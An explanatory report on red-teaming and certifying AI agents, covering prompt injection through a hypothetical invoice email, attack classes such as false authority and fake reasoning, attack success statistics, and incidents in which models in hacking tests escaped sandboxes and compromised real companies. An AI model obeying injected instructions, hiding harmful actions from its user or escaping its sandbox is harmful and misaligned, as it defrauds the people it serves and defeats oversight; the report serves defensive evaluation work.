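# Third-party testing and certification of AI agents, and whether small organisations can rely on it

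## AI agents, outside testing and certification: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and pursues a goal by calling tools and taking actions, with limited human supervision. Companies sell agents that answer customers, write code or handle office work. Agents work with access rights given by their owners, and an attacker who can steer an agent can use the same rights. Other companies now offer to attack an agent before criminals do, or to examine it against a published standard and certify the result. These services are new. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* dates AIUC-1, a certificate for individual agents, to 2025.

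Small organisations deal with these tests and certificates either as buyers who have nobody to test an agent, or as developers who must persuade customers that their agent is safe.

### What an agent consists of

Regulators have no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the parts that agents usually have: a language model, written instructions that set the agent's role, sometimes a memory, the ability to plan over several steps, and tools for writing to files, querying databases or making payments. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, has a shorter definition of an agent system: at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that connects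 the model to its tools.

An agent differs from a chatbot in having tools that let it act. If someone misleads a chatbot, it produces bad text, which does no further damage until a person acts on it. A misled agent may send money before a person can step in. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning the systems it can reach and whether it can change them or only read them, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides without a person. Autonomy ranges from a human approving every step to a human reading the logs afterwards. Two agents built on the same model can therefore carry very different risks.

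In an invented example, a 12-person accounting firm buys a certified email agent from a vendor, the company that builds and sells it. The firm connects the agent to its mailbox, client files and payment system. The agent sorts the mail, answers routine questions, files documents and pays supplier invoices. Nobody at the firm has a background in security, and the firm chose this agent in large part because of the certificate on the vendor's website.

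### Prompt injection, and why agents differ from ordinary software

An agent can fail in all the ways that ordinary software can, such as through a stolen password or a flaw in the login page. NIST distinguishes these risks from those that come from the model inside the system. The model may be exposed to hostile data during training or use, it may contain a backdoor that someone planted, or it may pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with it.

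Prompt injection is the main case of hostile data reaching an agent in use. It is text in the agent's input, or in content the agent reads, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. Without any access to the system itself, a candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

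An outsider might email the accounting firm what looks like a supplier's invoice, with a paragraph in white text telling the agent that the supplier's bank details have changed and asking it to use the new ones. A partner asks the agent to deal with the morning's invoices, which is a proper request. The scaffolding fetches the email and places its text in the model's input, next to the vendor's standing instructions and the partner's request. The model then predicts what text should follow. Often that will be a correct summary of the invoice, but sometimes it will be a command to the payment tool with the attacker's account number. The scaffolding carries out that command with the firm's own credentials, so the bank sees an ordinary payment by an authorised customer.

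Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted component that uses its privileges for someone who has none. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes this pattern. In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool attached to a procurement agent and inherits the agent's access to contracts and payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's trusted identity.

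Programmers have largely solved a problem similar to prompt injection, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. They use parameterised queries, which prevent the database from interpreting the form's contents as a command. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because a model has no separate channels for instructions and data and only predicts the next token in a run of text. Filters and special training make attacks harder, but he doubts they will ever remove the problem, and he advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. If he is right, no certifier can honestly claim that an agent is immune, only that attacks seldom succeed or do limited harm when they do.

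He proposes designing systems so that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. By that rule, the accounting firm's agent should have no payment tool, because it reads mail from strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise confining agents to low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The firm in the example has followed neither piece of advice. Many real buyers probably won't either, since access to the mailbox and the payments makes such an agent worth paying for.

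Agents can also respond to identical prompts with different actions, according to the same guidance, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context or changes in the agent's environment. This complicates any test. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail and would probably record a pass.

### Who controls which part

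Several organisations shape the agent that runs at the accounting firm. The model developer comes first, then the vendor, then the deployer, which is the organisation that connects the agent to its own data and tools and uses it. In a typical purchase, they divide control roughly as follows.

| Link in the chain | In the example | Controls | Has little or no control over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company whose model the vendor uses | Training; how well the model resists injected instructions; the release of new model versions | The agent's tools and the data it reads |
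| Vendor | The maker of the email agent | Choice of model; standing instructions; scaffolding; filters; the tools on offer; default settings | The inside of the model; what each customer connects |
| Deployer | The accounting firm | Which mailbox, files and accounts the agent can reach; payment limits; which actions need a person's approval | The model and the scaffolding |

NIST groups the possible defences into controls in the model, controls in the agent system, and human oversight, which includes approvals and access permissions. These groups fit this chain fairly well, though NIST does not assign them to anyone. Regulators are still working out who is responsible for what. IMDA warned in January 2026 that the number of parties involved diffuses accountability. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that a revised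 version of the framework separates the duties of companies that provide platforms from those of companies that build systems and applications on them.

The deployer's effect on an agent's safety is easy to underrate. Three of the five failure scenarios in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance begin with an organisation giving its agent more access than the job needs. These scenarios are illustrations, not a count of real incidents, but they involve the part of the system that a tester working for the vendor is least likely to see. When such a tester attacks the email agent before sale, the accounting firm has not yet set the agent's folder permissions and payment limits.

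### First, second and third parties

The vocabulary of testing and certification is much older than agents. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC keep it in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which grew out of terms for certifying manufactured goods. It classifies an assessment by who carries it out:

- A first party provides the thing under assessment. A vendor testing its own agent is a first party.
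- A second party has a user's interest in it, as a customer or prospective customer does.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

A red team is a group of people, often using automated tools, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. If the vendor employs them, their work is first-party testing. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an external body, such as a consultancy, is also first-party if that body acts for the provider and under the provider's control. So when a vendor says it "hired outside hackers", a buyer cannot tell whether the testing was first-party without knowing who chose the targets and who could cut the exercise short. The standard defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and does not mention who pays.

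*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts any assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as third-party. Read literally, that definition could include colleagues from another department. For a buyer, the useful definition is the stricter ISO/IEC one, under which third-party testing is done by an organisation that neither built the agent nor is buying it.

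Second-party testing is done by a product's buyer, or by a body that represents users, such as a consumer group or central purchasing organisation. For example, a large bank may send its own specialists to attack a product before signing a contract. A small accounting firm has the same right in principle but lacks the means to use it. In theory, small buyers could instead have a representative body test the product on behalf of many of them.

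### Test, audit, attestation, certificate, accreditation

Sales material tends to run these words together. They refer to different activities, and a buyer can learn something different from each.

In a test, someone follows a procedure to determine a characteristic of the agent. A test of the email agent might show that 6 of 300 hostile emails (invented figures) led it to disclose client data. That result applies to one version of the agent, in one set-up, against those emails, and does not establish whether 6 is acceptable. It also may not hold under other conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that existing evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture real conditions only in part.

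In an audit, the auditor starts from requirements fixed in advance, gathers evidence and decides how far the organisation or product meets them. The evidence may include test results, documents and interviews. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the object of an audit may be a product, a service, a process or a management system, and what the audit can establish depends on which of these it examines. An audit of a vendor's procedures for handling risk could find them excellent even if nobody had tested the agent with a hostile email. Kim and colleagues, however, use "audit" only for the examination of a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and "assurance" for work that also covers how people built and run the system.

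In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, "attestation" means issuing any statement that requirements have been shown to be met. When a provider issues the statement about itself, it is called a "declaration". A badge that a vendor designs for its own website is a declaration. Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, for an outside auditor's signed opinion on claims made by the organisation under review. SOC 2, a common report on a technology company's internal controls, is an attestation in this sense.

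A certificate is a third party's statement that a named product or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. It reduces a large body of evidence to a yes, which appeals to people who could not assess the evidence themselves. That yes applies only within what ISO/IEC call the scope of attestation. For an agent, this is the part of the certificate or report that records which agent, version, tools and data the certifier examined. A certificate is also not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If the email agent pays a fraudster, the accounting firm has no claim on the certifier merely because a certificate exists.

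Accreditation is a higher body's approval of a certifier or auditor. It can show that the higher body considers the certifier competent, but it doesn't involve examining the agent. Its value depends on who the higher body is. An accreditation body's authority may come from government, but ISO/IEC also allow it to come from contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme. Agent vendors can buy certification at both ends of this range. Zeltser notes that certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, come through accredited certification bodies, while the company behind AIUC-1 accredits that scheme's auditors itself. Auditors in both cases can accurately be called "accredited", so a buyer needs to know who accredited them to see the difference.

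### Two small organisations

The accounting firm is a small deployer that reads other people's certificates and can add almost no evidence of its own. Kim and colleagues observe that many organisations developing or deploying AI lack the capacity to design an assessment process for themselves, and a firm of twelve accountants is a clear example. The firm's one advantage is that it controls the agent's permissions. It can take away the payment tool immediately, without understanding anything about language models. The practical value of a certificate to the firm depends on how much it should change the firm's decision about whether to let the agent use that tool.

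A small vendor, by contrast, knows its agent well and can test it to some extent, but customers have little reason to take its word, so it needs a certificate or an equivalent. It must find the money and staff time, and decide which agent, tools and settings to have assessed. It is also responsible for the agent's language model, which another developer made and the vendor usually cannot inspect. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the industry what documentation model developers could supply to help downstream companies judge the security of their own agents.

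## How a tester attacks an agent and what the score means

Suppose the vendor of the accounting firm's email agent pays an outside tester to attack it before sale. The tester decides which attackers to imitate, builds a copy of the agent, attacks it many times, works out which attacks succeeded and writes a report. The report's main figure is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. Researchers have raised this figure from near zero to above 90% by changing only the attacks, so it means little to a buyer who doesn't know how the tester got it.

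### Building the test

The tester begins with a threat model, which describes what the attacker can write to, what they know about the agent, how often they can try and what they want. For the email agent, the obvious attacker is a stranger who can send mail to the firm but can't see what happens next. A more dangerous attacker has taken over a real supplier's mailbox and can continue a conversation the firm already trusts.

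*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page, could read the whole conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real criminals seldom know that much, so the paper treats its success rates as an upper bound. The bound applies only to a single exchange, because participants could not follow up within the same conversation. Following up can help an attacker a great deal. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that the testing company Promptfoo's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. Those attacks were jailbreaks,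 in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules, so the figures don't carry over directly to indirect injections, such as hidden text in an invoice.

The tester then builds a copy of the agent to attack, because it can't use the one that holds the firm's real files. The copy runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with invented data and imitation tools. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in one such environment. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models, published it in January 2025, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source test kit from ETH Zurich that imitates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario the agent receives a legitimate request from its user and then meets data containing a hidden malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent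 completes that task. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the kit and extending it, so a tester who uses a public kit unchanged may well get some results wrong.

The copy should match the product that customers will use, including the model version, standing instructions, filters and settings. Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 in its July 2026 system card, a technical report that accompanies a new model. Red-teamers' attacks through a web browser succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model without its safeguards, and never with the product's strongest safeguards switched on. Even one setting can change the result. With the older Claude Opus 4.8, letting the model think at length before acting cut the attackers' success rate in coding tests from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in browser tests from 17.8% to 31.5%.

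Testers next assemble the attacks, usually separating direct ones, in which the attacker talks to the agent, from indirect ones, in which the attacker plants text in something the agent will read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average and indirect attacks 27.1%. An email agent regularly reads text from outsiders, so a test made up mostly of hostile chat messages would miss its main weakness.

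Attacks also differ in technique. The competition papers describe several classes, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports more from attempts to break published defences.

| Class of attack | What the attacker does | How it might reach the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | Formats text to resemble instructions from the agent's maker or owner | An invoice contains a block that looks like the vendor's standing instructions |
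| Fake reasoning | Imitates the agent's own working notes | The notes conclude that someone has already checked the new bank details |
| False reset | Pretends that a new session has begun under different rules | An email announces that earlier restrictions have lapsed |
| False prerequisite | Presents the harmful action as a step in the user's own task | A supplier's "policy" requires a transfer before the invoice can be filed |
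| Fictional frame | Describes the situation as a simulation | A message claims that the payment tool moves no real money |

An attacker may also try to hide the attack. For an attack to count as successful, Dziemian and colleagues usually required the agent to take the harmful action and leave it out of its final reply, because users tend to read only the reply. A partner at the accounting firm who sees "all invoices processed" has no reason to open the log.

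### Running and judging the attacks

An agent's responses vary, so testers need to run each attack more than once. CAISI took five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts.

The average also covered tasks that differed greatly in severity. One made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, while another made it steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The theft succeeded less often than most of the other tasks, but CAISI argues that its low rate is no reason to ignore it. Making the agent run a malicious program was damaging and often succeeded. A buyer therefore learns more from a rate for each task than from an average. The accounting firm would want to know how often the agent paid the wrong person, and would care much less about how often it added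 a silly sentence to a summary.

Testers need a way to decide whether each attack worked. If the attacker wanted a payment, a program can check whether the agent called the payment tool with the attacker's account number. Deciding whether a reply misled the user requires interpretation, and testers often use another language model for this. Dziemian and colleagues used both methods. Their language-model judge scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion. They based the pass mark on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

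The choice of criterion changed the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition, took the harmful action in about 16% of cases. In about half of those, the judge also found that its reply concealed the action, so the published attack success rate was 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to the accounting firm, because the firm loses the money paid to a fraudster even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

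Language-model judges also make mistakes that an attacker can exploit. Nasr and colleagues, who checked their own successful attacks by hand, warn that these judges can be manipulated in the same kinds of ways as the systems they judge. A judge that runs on the same model as the agent may overlook the same faults the agent does. In the earlier Gray Swan competition, automated judges gave a quick first verdict and human experts from the government institutes reviewed appeals. Few small vendors could afford expert review of every result, but a tester can at least check by hand every attack judged successful and a sample of those judged to have failed.

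The success rate also depends on which total the tester divides by. Participants in the late-2025 competition made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which is reasonable, since an attacker's failed drafts are attempts too. Another tester could divide by submissions and publish a figure four times as high from the same data.

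A low rate may also mean that the agent is less useful. An agent that refuses to read any email would have an attack success rate of zero. The tester should therefore give the agent ordinary tasks, with its defences on and off, and compare how many it completes. If a filter wrongly held back 2% of genuine mail and the accounting firm received 200 genuine emails a day, someone would have to release four of them by hand, and the firm would probably ask the vendor to turn the filter down eventually. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters of this kind and found that the filters raised more false alarms than the other defences in the study.

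The report should let a reader reconstruct all of these choices. At a minimum, it should state the agent's version and settings, the tools it had, the threat model, the source of the attacks, the number of attempts per scenario, the method of judging, and the results for each harmful action. It should also record what the vendor fixed and whether the tester attacked the agent again afterwards. A vendor that does not want to publish working attacks can omit their text and still report the numbers.

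### What a clean record proves

Suppose the tester makes 300 attempts on the email agent and none succeeds. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is therefore about 1%. For n attempts with no successes, the bound is about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

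If some attempts succeed, the measured rate is also uncertain. Six successes in 300 attempts is 2%, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 4.3%.

A 1% success rate per attempt can be a serious risk in software that sorts mail, because emails cost almost nothing to send and an attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A firm could easily accept a product with a "99% block rate" without noticing that it may carry a 63% chance of paying a fraudster, which the firm would never knowingly accept.

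Real attempts are rarely independent, so a formula that assumes they are often overstates the danger of repetition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, a standard set of test attacks. Strong attacks got through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The gap is probably because the agent fails quickly in some situations and hardly ever in others, so further attempts add little once attacks have succeeded in the easy situations. Testers should therefore measure success over repeated attempts directly rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

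Large totals can also mislead. Tests for a certificate such as AIUC-1 can run to thousands of simulated attacks. In an invented test with 5,000 attempts and no successes, the 3/n bound for the whole test is 0.06%. But if the tester divided the attempts equally among 50 kinds of risk, each kind got only 100, and the bound for any one of them, such as fraudulent payments, is 3%. If the buyer wants 95% confidence that all 50 bounds hold at once, each rises to nearly 7%. And if the 5,000 attempts are 50 attacks, each slightly reworded a hundred times, they provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent attempts.

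The Opus 5 system card shows how uneven an agent's risk can be. In computer-use tests, where the model operates a screen with mouse and keyboard, Anthropic ran 200 attack attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Overall, 0.54% succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes came from one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. A customer whose work resembles that scenario would underestimate the risk by relying on the average.

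A more serious problem is that all these calculations treat the test as a sample of what will happen later. This works for a factory that tests 300 bolts, because later bolts come off the same line and do not adapt to the test. An attacker, however, looks for inputs that the tester did not try. If 299 phrasings fail and one works, the attacker can use that one against every customer of the same agent. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten. Against the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded, although the success rates against those models in the competition were very low. The low rates mainly measured how hard it was to find a good attack, and an attacker who has already found one is much more likely to succeed.

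For the same reason, a narrow statistical range offers limited reassurance. In the late-2025 competition, attacks on tool-using agents succeeded 4.82% of the time, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because participants made many attempts, and it does not reflect how skilled they were.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the tester studies how the agent and its defences behave and revises the attacks accordingly. Adaptive testing takes more skill and money, and it can produce very different scores.

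CAISI made the comparison in its January 2025 hijacking tests, on one agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model had ranked among the best at resisting hijacks in AgentDojo's results. The strongest attack already in the kit succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in the imitation office workspace, and tried them on other tasks that they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments, so the weakness they exploited wasn't limited to the set of tasks they were written for.

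Nasr and colleagues did something similar to 12 published defences, most of whose inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers generated attacks, tried them on the defended system, scored how close each came to its goal, then modified the more promising ones and tried again. They used several methods to do this, including a language model that learned from its scores and a public contest with over 500 participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. Two defences that try to keep the model's attention on the user's request had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, but the adaptive search got past them more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through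 71%.

In 2025, the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Automated attackers have probably improved since, but the gap is a reason to ask whether a tester's staff attacked the agent themselves or only ran a tool.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken and did not try to measure how expensive that would be. They gave their attackers generous computing resources and, for some defences, inside information such as a filter's confidence score. A criminal who sends the same fake invoice to 10,000 small businesses may not bother to study any one agent. The paper acknowledges that filters stop some of these unsophisticated attacks, so a static test is of some use for checking an agent against attacks already in circulation. It is poor evidence of how the agent would perform against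 an attacker who makes an effort, and one such attack can work against thousands of firms if they all use the same agent.

Testers can also get adaptive attacks from a public competition. In the Gray Swan competition of March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models across 44 scenarios, including medical records, shopping and finance. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of these (roughly 3.4%) led an agent to break its rules. Every model eventually failed at every type of behaviour targeted. The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark called ART. With one ART attack per behaviour, agents broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten, most agents failed on nearly all of them. The rate is so much higher than 3.4% largely because the organisers chose attacks they had already seen work, as a criminal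 would.

### Results on newer models

By late 2025 the best models were much harder to attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyse, 464 participants attacked 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. These rates are far lower than the 27.1% for indirect attacks in the spring of 2025, but the comparison exaggerates the progress because the two competitions defined and counted success differently.

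Some attacks worked widely. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A single participant produced all 63 successful versions. A tester without someone that skilled could have attacked the same agents for weeks and reported much better results for them.

Claude models then did so well on ART that it no longer distinguished between them, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. A small vendor could likewise have an excellent score because its certificate rests on an old list of attacks. The system card for Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The 15-attempt figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT 5.6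 Luna, from the same family as Sol. Switching an agent from Sol to Luna would more than double this measure of risk, even if the vendor's own code stayed the same.

Anthropic made the comparison and has an interest in the result, although it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have had some. A more serious problem is that the benchmark reuses attacks that people developed on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore look nearly immune to reused attacks.

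Anthropic makes this point about static benchmarks itself and reports adaptive tests as well. For coding and computer use it employed Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking switched on:

| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
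|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Web browser | 129 × 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

In the coding row, about one attempt in 180 succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts got through at least once in a third of the scenarios, so both ways of counting matter. Anthropic considers this a harsh test because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact situation, and they risk discovery if they keep trying. But Shade learned its coding attacks on earlier models and then used them on the newer ones, so it had not fully adapted to Opus 5.

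The browser result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios a big deal, but notes that OpenAI conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 1,290 attempts would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.23%. But the ten attempts within each scenario resemble each other, and if we should count scenarios instead of attempts, the bound is 2.3%. The result is still good evidence that a strong model with layers of protection around it can withstand skilled attackers in situations like these. It is much weaker evidence that the model can withstand an attacker who has time to study those layers.

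A buyer also can't assume that a good result in one setting will hold in another. In the coding tests, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded, compared with 29.7% in the browser tests without safeguards. If the vendor of the email agent advertises its model developer's coding results, the accounting firm learns little about how the agent will handle an invoice.

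Testing has begun to move from bare models to finished products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026. It has since organised a three-week public contest, with large prizes, for injections against production agents, meaning models together with the scaffolding that customers use. Such contests suit large developers that can sponsor them. They are useful to a small vendor mainly as evidence about the model underneath its product.

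### Tests that reached real companies

An agent under attack may send messages, delete files or move money, and the sandbox is supposed to keep these actions from affecting anyone. Several sandboxes failed in 2026. Most of the known failures occurred in tests by Irregular, an Israeli security company that examines models for large developers.

The tests measured how well models could hack, so they differed from an attack on an email agent. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* points out that the models were told to break into imitation companies and that researchers had reduced their normal safeguards. Irregular's test machines should have been offline, but some were connected to the internet. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Anthropic attributed its cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular,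 which left the machines online although the models had been told the machines were offline.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six of them, across three incidents, had compromised three real organisations. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that in one incident an invented target had the same name as a real company. In another, a model published harmful code that 15 real systems then ran. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests too, and by November Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* also listed Google.

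Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that human error and time pressure had led to the wrong set-up, and that the company had fixed it the same day. Earlier, Irregular had said that three of the cases were the same fault in its test environment. In August it would not tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients. A week later it published an account of the failure, and critics attacked it for not stating how many times its tests had reached real systems.

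The best-known incident of the summer had a different cause. In an internal OpenAI test, models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media's commentary rightly distinguishes this from the Irregular cases. A tester can prevent a wrong setting by checking it, but guarding against an unknown flaw takes several barriers, so that a single failure does not let the model out.

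A tester of the email agent would not ask it to hack anyone. But a successful injection could still make it email a real client or pay a real account if the copy contains a working password that somebody forgot to remove. Before the test begins, the vendor should expect the tester to provide:

- imitation mailboxes and payment services, with passwords that work nowhere else;
- the result of a check, made before each set of runs, that the agent cannot reach outside systems, since an instruction to the agent that it is offline does nothing to disconnect it;
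- names and addresses for invented companies that do not belong to real ones;
- live monitoring, with someone who has the authority to stop the test;
- a dated record of the agent's version and the test environment's settings for every run;
- a written commitment to inform the vendor and any outsider whom the test affects.

The dated record matters because a tester may discover a fault much later. SC Media's commentary raises the question of whether a tester who finds a wrong setting after three months could tell a client if that client's runs had used it. The commentary also reports that Irregular has since described work on documenting its set-ups, sharing evidence with clients and rechecking its environments. A client may need to know which settings were used even when nobody has been harmed. If the tested copy of the email agent had an extra connection or lacked one of the agent's filters,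 the success rate applies to a system that the vendor does not sell, and the tester would have to run the attacks again.

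## Outside testers compared with an in-house red team

The vendor of the email agent could run many of these attacks with its own staff. It already has the agent, and kits such as AgentDojo are free. However, an in-house red team and an outside tester may produce different evidence even if they use identical methods, because the outside tester sees only what the company shows it.

| | In-house red team | Outside tester |
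|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Knows the design, past faults and planned changes | Starts from what the vendor hands over |
| Access | Code, standing instructions and logs, but seldom the inside of a bought-in model | Often only the finished product, as a user meets it |
| Timing | Can attack every build | Often arrives near launch, for a fixed period |
| Freedom to publish | Management decides | The contract decides; researchers whom nobody hired are freer but may face legal threats |
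| Breadth of experience | One company's products | Many clients' agents |
| Power to get faults fixed | Direct contact with the engineers | Can recommend, refuse to endorse, or sometimes publish |
| Cost | Salaries all year | A fee for each test |

Outside testers' biggest advantage is probably that they test many clients' agents. When an attack works against one client's agent, they can try it on the next client's. An in-house team may never have thought of that attack, even after two years of testing the same product. Attacks do carry over. In the late-2025 Gray Swan competition, a single template worked against nine models.

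In-house staff usually find it easier to get faults fixed, since they know which engineer to ask and can check the next build. Outsiders sometimes get no answer. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) recall in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that researchers told several companies that one imperceptible change to a text's encoding could mislead their language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. But an in-house team may be under pressure to approve a product because its manager is also responsible for the launch date. An outside tester paid by the vendor faces pressure too, but can refuse to endorse the result.

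### What a tester can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the standard case for giving outsiders more access. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Black-box access:** the tester sends inputs and studies the outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the tester also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words.
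- **White-box access:** the tester can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can retrain it.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the tester gets background material, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

The main argument for white-box access is that a language model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs matter, and can find failures but can't prove that there are none. With white-box access, a tester can calculate how a slight change in the input would alter the output and use that to guide the search. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, by developing them on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then trying them on the closed ones.

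A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the email agent ignores a fake invoice, the tester doesn't know whether the model resisted the instruction or a filter removed it first. This matters to the accounting firm because an agent that relies entirely on its filter may fail once someone finds wording that gets past it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box testing. Such testing gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves in practice, and the tester does not need a theory of how the system works inside. This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because a test can be necessary without being sufficient. Finding out how often the email agent's model obeys a hidden instruction requires attacking the agent, since a review of its code would not reveal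 this.

Developers resist giving more access mainly because they fear leaks of trade secrets or of models that others could misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could analyse models through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators of the most advanced models still often have only black-box access. It proposes three levels of access, each giving evaluators deeper access to the model and more background information than the one before.

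Much of this debate concerns model weights, which the email agent's vendor doesn't have either. The vendor does have everything around the model, and an outside tester who doesn't receive it can miss a good deal:

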